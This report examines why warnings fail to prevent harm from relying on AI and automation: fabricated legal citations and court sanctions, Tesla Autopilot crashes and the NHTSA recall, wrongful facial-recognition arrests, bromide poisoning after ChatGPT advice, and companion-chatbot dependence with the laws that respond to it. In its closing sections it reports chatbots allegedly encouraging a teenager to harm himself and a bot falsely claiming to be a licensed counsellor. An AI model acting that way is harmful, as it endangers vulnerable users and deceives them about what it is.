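Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm that advises OpenAI, had some of the most demanding rules of any user in the record. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. *In re Prince USA* (Dietderich, 2026), a letter to the judge from Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, describes its safeguards. Lawyers had to complete two tracked training modules before they could use generative AI tools. The training repeatedly mentioned invented citations and inaccurate quotations, and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Failing to verify AI output independently breached firm policy.

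Dietderich told the court that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the policy. The firm's ordinary review of legal citations, a separate safeguard, then missed the errors. This second failure matters more for the design of safeguards because the review did not depend on anyone remembering a warning about AI. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, some of which fixed ordinary human mistakes rather than hallucinations.

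The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Atherton lists a 2025 brief from Boies Schiller itself that allegedly contained a nonexistent case.

The training may still have been useful, since any errors it helped lawyers catch would not appear in the record. But the case shows that a blunt general warning, backed by a threat of discipline, can reach its readers and still fail to prevent an error. Time pressure may have contributed, since the motion was an emergency filing.

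### Legal research tools, search answers and a tribunal

To avoid fabricated citations, some lawyers have switched from general chatbots to products made for legal research. Many of these use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of real documents and writes an answer from the results. This reduces fabrication, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but the tools still appear in court orders. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries for lawyers, and roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 named a product sold to lawyers.

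In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw, and a federal appeals court wrote in April 2026 that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Atherton's entry describes the errors as false quotations. These are harder to catch than invented cases because a lawyer who looks up the citation finds a real decision and may stop there. Catching them requires reading the decision. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, observed in February 2026 that false quotations and false statements of law are now a common form of the problem.

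In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer tried to correct a brief by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal propositions in place, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

AI errors can also enter professional work when nobody has decided to use an AI tool. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in a case reported in November 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report in which the *Guardian* said it understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone searching online for a case may not think of the text above the results as AI output, and so would not think of an office policy on AI.

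Judges are the last check on false citations, and they can fail too. Atherton lists an August 2024 incident in which a decision of India's National Company Law Tribunal, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, reportedly relied on invented precedents. When a tribunal adopts an invented precedent, the error gains official authority, and the losing side may have to appeal to remove it. Real rulings can also spread invented cases by discussing them. UNC Law Library reports that LexisNexis has begun to place a notice above decisions with "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

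One English case involved unsafe use without any invented source. A police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, and the force removed the officer from frontline duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage. A victim statement is supposed to be the victim's own account, so the officer should not have given the task to Copilot at all, even if every fact in the statement had been verified as correct.

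### Reports and policy papers

Other professional documents have fewer checks than court filings. Atherton's list includes a report by the consulting firm KPMG that allegedly contained hallucinated citations and inaccurate case studies of AI agents. It also includes a revised white paper from South Africa's Home Affairs department whose fictitious references reportedly came from AI. A white paper sets out government policy, so readers may take its references as the evidence for that policy.

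The two cases show that the same kind of error occurs outside the law, but they add little on whether documentation could have stopped it. Opposing lawyers don't search a consultant's footnotes for weaknesses, and judges don't order the authors to say who checked them. Without an investigation, the public rarely learns whether the authors had an AI policy or had received training.

### Whether sanctions and publicity have slowed the flow

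Penalties have become harsher. In 2025 Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow from an Alabama case and wrote that fabricated citations called for more than "the reprimands and modest fines that have become common", according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*. The law firm Steptoe reports that five days before the order in *Withers*, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months.

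Most lawyers on Charlotin's list fared better than this. Of the 587 US entries for lawyers, Vaquill found that 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Judges also differ widely in how they respond. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority merely urged the lawyer to take care, despite what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge fined two lawyers but spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute. In *Withers*, by contrast, local counsel paid $1,000 each and lost the case.

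Judges imposed some of the penalties partly for what the lawyers did after the error came to light. Castel would not have punished Schwartz and LoDuca if they had admitted the problem at once, according to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*. The Fifth Circuit likewise wrote in 2026 that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser sanction. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly, but it also reduces the penalty they can expect for not checking.

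Even a direct warning did not stop some lawyers, including Wilson. Another lawyer promised the Alabama Supreme Court that it would not happen again and then, as a justice noted, cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that another court sanctioned at least one other repeat offender in the same week. These cases show that deterrence can fail, but they don't show how often it does.

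Courts have also tried general instructions. Some judges have standing orders, applying to every case before them, that require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they have checked the result. The Fifth Circuit proposed such a certificate for its whole region but decided against it, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). *Withers* suggests that these certificates have limits. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, anyone who signs a filing already certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, yet McClinton's signature was on two briefs that he had never read. An AI certificate might also have been added to those briefs without his reading them.

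Some people also expected publicity to help prevent further cases. Castel treated the attention around *Mata* as a reason not to punish the lawyers more severely. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers". Two years later, he called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

A running total can only rise, so the rising total is only weak support for Willison's second thoughts. The quarterly figures Robert reports for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then to 376. The fourth quarter had reached 117 by 23 November, a pace that would bring it to about 200. Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions, and a decision can come long after the filing. The gap in *Withers* was about seven months. Britain also shows no decline yet. The barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases in early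 September, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), and 100 by late October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

A rise or fall in recorded cases can't show whether sanctions work, because the count is the product of four quantities: the number of filings written with AI, the share of them in which the AI invents a source, the share of those that people file without catching the error, and the share of those errors that a court notices and Charlotin records. Sanctions and warnings mainly affect the third. The following figures are hypothetical.

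| | Filings written with AI | With an invented source | Error not caught before filing | Noticed and recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2% | 50% | 20% | 200 |
| Use doubles, lawyers check more | 200,000 | 2% | 30% | 20% | 240 |
| Models then improve, lawyers check less | 200,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 20% | 120 |

In the second row, lawyers have become much more careful, but the count still rises by a fifth. In the third, the count halves even though they are more careless than at the start.

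The other quantities have been changing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina summarises a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, which found that people representing themselves have brought more federal cases, with more filings in them, since generative AI arrived. Both trends push the count up. Charlotin attributes the recent fall largely to better models and tools, which would reduce the second quantity. The shift from invented cases to false quotations could lower the fourth, because courts would notice fewer of the remaining errors.

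Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives some evidence of whether measures aimed at lawyers work. Better models should help both groups, but suspensions, bar referrals and firm policies affect only lawyers. If those measures were working well, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. It was about 40% of US cases in early June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, and still about 40% in Vaquill's count in October. The evidence is weak because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other litigants, and the harshest orders are too recent to have affected many of these decisions. Courts have also begun to fine people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 in the United States by March 2026, more than half of them since December.

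## Physical harm and wrongful arrest despite written warnings

Opposing lawyers or judges often catch an invented citation before it affects the outcome of a case. But a driver at highway speed has only seconds to catch an error, and police may not notice their mistake until the wrong person is in a cell. Driver assistance, facial recognition and medical chatbots have all come with written warnings, yet people have been killed, jailed or poisoned after they or others relied on them. The record for driver assistance is the most detailed, because cars log both the alerts they display and what the driver does next.

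### What Tesla told its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as a Level 2 system, meaning that the car can steer, accelerate and brake but the driver must supervise it constantly. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the information that a driver of a 2019 Model S received:

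- Before using Autosteer for the first time, the driver had to park and enable it on the touchscreen.
- Each time the driver engaged it, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.
- If the driver overrode the cruise control with the accelerator for six seconds, an alert warned that it would not brake.
- If the driver ignored repeated prompts to pay attention, the car switched Autopilot off, which Tesla calls a "strikeout".
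- The owner's manual, also on the touchscreen, had several pages of warnings. One told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads and never to depend on it to choose a path.

The manual named the kinds of road on which drivers should not use Autopilot, but the software did not enforce that limit. Drivers could still engage the system on roads the manual excluded, such as a two-lane county road with no street lighting.

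### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no collision warning and did not apply its emergency brakes.

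McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds.

He had received many warnings. In three months of ownership, he had 23 strikeouts, many less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept driving with Autopilot on. On his last drive, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. According to the timestamps in the order, an alert that the cruise control would not brake appeared about 66 seconds before the impact. No other alert followed until Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash.

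McGee had therefore noticed the warnings and learned how to clear them. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. According to the plaintiffs, however, he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. If so, he understood the general warning but was wrong about this hazard. The parties disputed what he expected of the car and whether he had read the manual. His testimony should be treated with some caution, because a driver who has killed someone has reason to emphasise what he expected the car to do.

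It is also uncertain how much Autopilot contributed. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without it, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

### What the regulator found in 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, looked for a pattern across many crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, its staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

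- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, usually by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on.

The frontal crashes give the best evidence about driver attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives results for the 109 in which investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

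| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met the software's attention requirements at the time, so Tesla's system counted them as engaged even though, according to NHTSA's analysis, they were not.

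The investigators put much of the blame on the design. They called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on attention with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas competing systems paused and resumed by themselves. A Tesla driver who wanted to stay involved, as the manual required, had to keep turning Autosteer back on. Parasuraman and Riley had warned in 1997 that designers can promote misuse in this way.

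Investigators selected only crashes for the 467 cases, so these figures leave out drivers who looked up in time to avoid one and are not crash rates. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla generally receives automatic crash data only when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report. The data show that many drivers who crashed were not paying attention, but they don't show how many Autopilot users overall were inattentive or whether drivers without Autopilot were more attentive.

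### The recall and whether it worked

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Quartz reports that the company disagreed with the agency's analysis. The recall consisted of software changes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists these changes and several concerns.

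| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers switched off Autosteer without realising it | An option that makes steering and cruise control switch off together | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers could change it even while moving |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Did not block use on those roads |
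| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they engaged it | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
| Drivers stopped paying attention during the drive | One-week suspension after three or five strikeouts | Applied only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Only the last change improved a warning without altering the checks or controls. The suspension takes the feature away from people who ignore the alerts. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, so he would probably have reached the limit long before his crash.

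NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 recalled cars, or 99%, that had received the software update by the end of 2025. A manual could never reach so many drivers so reliably, but the figure measures only delivery of the software.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall's changes were enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced the inquiry. The regulator had already found 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars, with no recorded injuries. When its test centre covered the camera that watches the driver, it detected no difference between the updated and older software in when warnings began. The product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports found in February 2024 that, with the camera covered and one hand resting on the wheel, its car neither limited Autopilot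 nor warned the driver to pay attention, according to Quartz. It also found that the more visible alerts drew drivers' eyes away from the road.

NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion to this inquiry. In principle, comparing crashes before and after the recall could show whether stronger alerts on two million cars helped, but the published crash counts are consistent with almost any answer.

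| Period | Crashes of the three kinds | Approximate months | Crashes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to August 2022 | 251 | 56 | 4.5 |
| August 2022 to August 2023 | 216 | 12 | 18 |
| December 2023 to April 2024, updated cars only | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Compared with the year before August 2023, crashes fell by three quarters after the recall. Compared with the earlier period, they did not fall at all. Neither comparison is sound, for several reasons:

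- **Mileage.** The number of Teslas and the distance they drove on Autopilot changed over these years, and the counts do not allow for it.
- **Reporting.** The earlier crashes came from a detailed review of video and vehicle data. The later ones came from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order. The 20 crashes after the recall were a preliminary count, and some reports may have arrived later.
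- **Season.** The period after the recall ran from December to April, when slippery roads are more common in much of the country.
- **Other updates.** Tesla also released software outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, so a fall in those crashes might have nothing to do with alerts.
- **Several changes at once.** Even a real fall would not show whether the larger text, the closer monitoring or the threat of suspension had caused it.

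Better data would solve some of these problems. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the update. Comparing the two groups in the same week would remove the effects of season and fleet growth. It would not remove differences between owners who install updates promptly and those who don't. Also, with 99% of cars updated, few cars without the update remain for comparison.

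### The verdict and the name "Autopilot"

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla over the Key Largo crash. Before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla, in its defence, said it expects drivers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded about $43 million for Tesla's share of the losses, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

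Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the jury's figures, that reduction would cut the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

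The federation and three other industry groups had filed their own brief for Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that Tesla gave extensive warnings and that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. It also objects to the three safeguards the plaintiffs wanted: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and braking automatically for hazards outside the lane. None was standard in 2019, and the brief argues that such braking could make cars stop for nonexistent hazards and cause rear-end collisions.

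That last objection is reasonable, since a safeguard can have drawbacks. The argument about warnings is harder to defend on safety grounds. The brief cites a news article whose headline suggests that warning labels "may be pointless" because there are so many of them. If drivers ignore most labels, another label would probably not have saved Benavides Leon. But by the same reasoning, the manual is a weak defence against misuse that Tesla could foresee. All three safeguards would have changed the car rather than its documentation.

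Another dispute is whether the product's name contradicted its manual. NHTSA concluded that "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers use words such as "assist" or "team". Tesla's advertising went further. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial, *Paint It Black*, which showed a car driving itself and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the footage.

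Drivers usually learn a system's name and see its advertising before they read the manual, and they hear the name far more often. A driver who already thinks of the car as self-driving may take an instruction to keep both hands on the wheel as a legal formality, which is close to the message of the commercial. In Wogalter's model of how warnings work, such a warning fails because the driver doesn't believe it, and clearer wording in the manual would do little to change that.

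The evidence that this happened in Key Largo is weak. Nothing in the record shows that McGee saw the commercial, and he did not think statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his purchase. He did say he had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one in which Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel. NHTSA's conclusion about the name is also a judgement about likely effects rather than an experimental result.

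California's motor vehicle department made a similar complaint. When Fortune (2025) reported on the verdict, the department was seeking to withdraw Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, partly over names it considered misleading. By February 2026, Tesla had avoided a halt to its sales, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

### Facial recognition and the "investigative lead"

Police who use facial recognition often receive a warning on the same page as the results, whereas Tesla's most detailed warnings were in a manual that a driver might never open. The software compares a picture of a suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Many police agencies mark the results as an investigative lead only, which means officers may use them to decide whom to investigate but not as grounds for an arrest.

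Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, was the first person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. The *New York Times* reported the case in 2020. Someone had stolen watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, and the Michigan State Police matched a blurry image of the thief to Williams's old driving licence photograph. They wrote in bold capitals on their report that the match was not a positive identification and did not give probable cause for arrest. Detroit detectives then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

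The detectives may well have read the warning and thought they had complied with it. The report called for further investigation, and a line-up is an ordinary form of it. But this line-up could not reveal the software's error. The software searches for the face most like the one in the picture, so an innocent person it selects will usually resemble the thief. A witness comparing the same picture with a handful of faces will tend to pick that person for the same reason. The second identification therefore adds little, though it looks like confirmation. The detectives needed a different kind of evidence, such as Williams's whereabouts on the day.

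In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. Atherton lists two more arrests among the cases that editors added to the AI Incident Database in mid-2026. Maryland police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead when they wrongly arrested and detained Kimberlee Williams in 2021. Florida police reportedly arrested Robert Dillon after a false match in 2024. Williams's case took about five years to enter the database, so there are probably other cases that aren't yet known.

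In January 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on 23 police departments with records detailed enough to examine. It found that 15 had arrested people identified by facial recognition without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, though most of those 15 had policies requiring officers to corroborate such leads. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, not arrests, so a department that skipped corroboration once counts the same as one that skipped it every week. Departments with detailed records may not be typical, and some of the people arrested may have been guilty. Even so, the finding suggests that a written rule to corroborate does not ensure that officers do it, much as the verification policy in *Withers* did not ensure that Williams, the city's lawyer, looked up her citations.

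Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024 tried a different approach. The city paid $300,000 and agreed to these rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely on the basis of a facial recognition result.
- They may not arrest anyone solely on the basis of a line-up that follows directly from such a result. They need independent evidence first.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
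- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The old report stated that a match was not enough but left detectives to decide what further evidence they needed. The settlement specifically forbids the inadequate check they had relied on. A supervisor or a judge can then ask what the independent evidence is before anyone is arrested, so the safeguard no longer depends on how one detective interprets a warning.

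It will be hard to tell from arrests alone whether this works. Three wrongful arrests of this kind in Detroit became public in the five years before the settlement, or 0.6 a year. At that rate, four years would bring 2.4 cases on average, with about a 9% chance of none, so four years without a known case would be encouraging but not conclusive. The audit could be more informative because it examines how officers obtained warrants, whether or not the arrested person was innocent.

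### Bromide poisoning and medical advice from chatbots

Police departments and carmakers can at least set rules for their users or limit what a product does. A person who asks a chatbot a medical question at home has no supervisor, and often no one else knows about the answer.

In August 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues published such a case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His paranoia worsened, he began to hallucinate, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold after he tried to leave. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. Bromide poisoning was familiar to doctors in the early twentieth century, when bromide salts were common sedatives, but it is now rare.

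Once he had improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so they do not know exactly what he asked, what ChatGPT answered, or whether the answer came with a warning. They judged from the timing that he had used an older version, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered. It contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they thought a doctor would have asked.

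That test shows that the model could give a dangerous answer, but not that it gave this man the same one. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, though the doctors thought the answer had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the chatbot's statement might have been chemically correct and harmful only when applied to food. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not have helped much, because a chemistry textbook would have confirmed the statement if he had checked. He needed to know that sodium bromide is toxic when eaten in the same amounts as table salt.

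OpenAI's terms at the time of publication also stated that its services were not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Someone changing their diet may not think of it as treatment, even if they have read the terms.

The case shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often. Andrew Bean and colleagues provide broader evidence in a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK, first released in 2025. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios, then had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had help from a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

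The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in about 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. They did no better than the control group. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, takes this gap as a sign that the interaction between person and model can go wrong even when the model performs well alone.

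The transcripts show that some participants left out important symptoms. In many conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant's final answer omitted it. This second failure is closer to underreliance than to overreliance, and a warning to be sceptical could make it worse. The man with bromide poisoning seems to have had the opposite problem, acting on a suggestion he should have rejected, and a single notice below every answer cannot correct both problems.

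The trial is a limited guide to current practice because its models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those available now. The participants were also imagining their illnesses, so they had less reason to describe symptoms carefully than a person in pain would. The trial did not test warnings, and it cannot show how many people in the control group would have been harmed by their usual sources. But it does show that a model's score on medical questions is a poor measure of how safely the public can use it.

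### Knowing the rule and acting on it

McGee knew that he had to watch the road, and the Detroit detectives had a report that said a match was not enough for an arrest, but they misjudged where the danger lay at that moment. McGee apparently thought that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and the detectives treated a line-up as independent evidence. The man who bought sodium bromide probably missed the difference between a chemical substitute and a dietary one. In all three cases, nothing stopped the people involved from going ahead without an adequate check.

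That pattern comes only from failures because these records, like the incident databases, leave out almost every case in which a warning worked, such as when a detective reads the notice and drops a weak lead. The warnings may have prevented many more injuries and arrests than these cases describe, or very few.

For cars, the data missing from the incident record may exist. Tesla's software issues the attention warnings, and NHTSA's letter asked the company for weekly counts of them alongside the mileage. Data on what drivers did in the seconds after each warning would show how often it made them put their hands back on the wheel, but not whether they were watching the road.

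## Emotional dependence on chatbots and reminders that they are not human

A person who depends on a chatbot for comfort or company can be harmed even if every reply is sensible and kind. The harm builds up over months as the conversations displace friends, sleep or schoolwork. Checking for errors, as a lawyer can do by looking up a citation or a driver by watching the road, may not prevent it. The MIT category includes both emotional dependence and the acceptance of wrong outputs because in both cases people rely on a system for more than it can safely give.

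The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence as intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of mind such as self-deception. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, assesses dependence by what becomes less important to them than the chatbot, not just by how often they use it. One user reported a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable.

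A warning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help a lonely person who wants company, since they have nothing to check. Lawmakers have therefore turned to recurring reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

### Three cases and the notices on the screen

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with a chatbot on Character.AI, where bots play characters. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that its product had drawn him into harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, assuming at that stage that her allegations were true. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar suits, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

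The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Setzer knew the chatbot was not a person. A message above every chat told users that everything the characters said was made up.

A California legislative analysis of a chatbot bill describes a 17-year-old autistic boy in Texas who became increasingly isolated after becoming strongly attached to a chatbot. His parents tried to limit his use. The chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself, and he lost about 20 pounds.

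Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, TechCrunch reported in November 2025. OpenAI also cited a page that tells users not to rely on the chatbot's output without checking it. That instruction is about accuracy and offers little to a teenager confiding in the chatbot.

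ChatGPT's standing notice at the time warned of mistakes but did not mention attachment. Character.AI's notices were blunter, but its bots could contradict them. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes one that claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. Users read its replies throughout the conversation, while one small line at the bottom of the screen stated that it was AI and "not a real person", and told them to treat everything it said as fiction. Tesla's drivers faced a similar contradiction between the name "Autopilot" and the manual.

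### What the laws require

New York was the first US state to regulate companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*. California followed with SB 243, then replaced that law's rules for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine. The table compares the reminders these laws require.

| Law | Start | Who receives the notice | Content and interval |
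|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Users of any age | Not a human; at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours |
| California, SB 243, general rule | 1 January 2026 | All users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Artificially generated and not human; no interval |
| California, SB 243, minors | 1 January 2026 | Users the operator knows are under 18 | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human; at least every three hours |
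| California, Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 | Users under 18 | The child is interacting with AI, in language suited to a child; "periodically" in long conversations |

New York's reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview published by Michigan State University. Both states' laws require operators to refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts.

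An earlier draft of California's SB 243, summarised in a California Senate analysis, required reminders that the chatbot is not human for every user, at the start of each conversation and every three hours. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), kept the three-hour interval only for known minors. A lot of heavy use happens in sessions shorter than that. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every evening spends 17.5 hours a week with it and never triggers the three-hour reminder.

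Adam's Law was signed on 10 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. A child on those settings would never reach a three-hour reminder. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in a child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone.

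California may require no recurring reminder for minors in the first six months of 2027. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January, and its deletion of the three-hour reminder appears to apply from that date, but the new periodic notice does not begin until 1 July.

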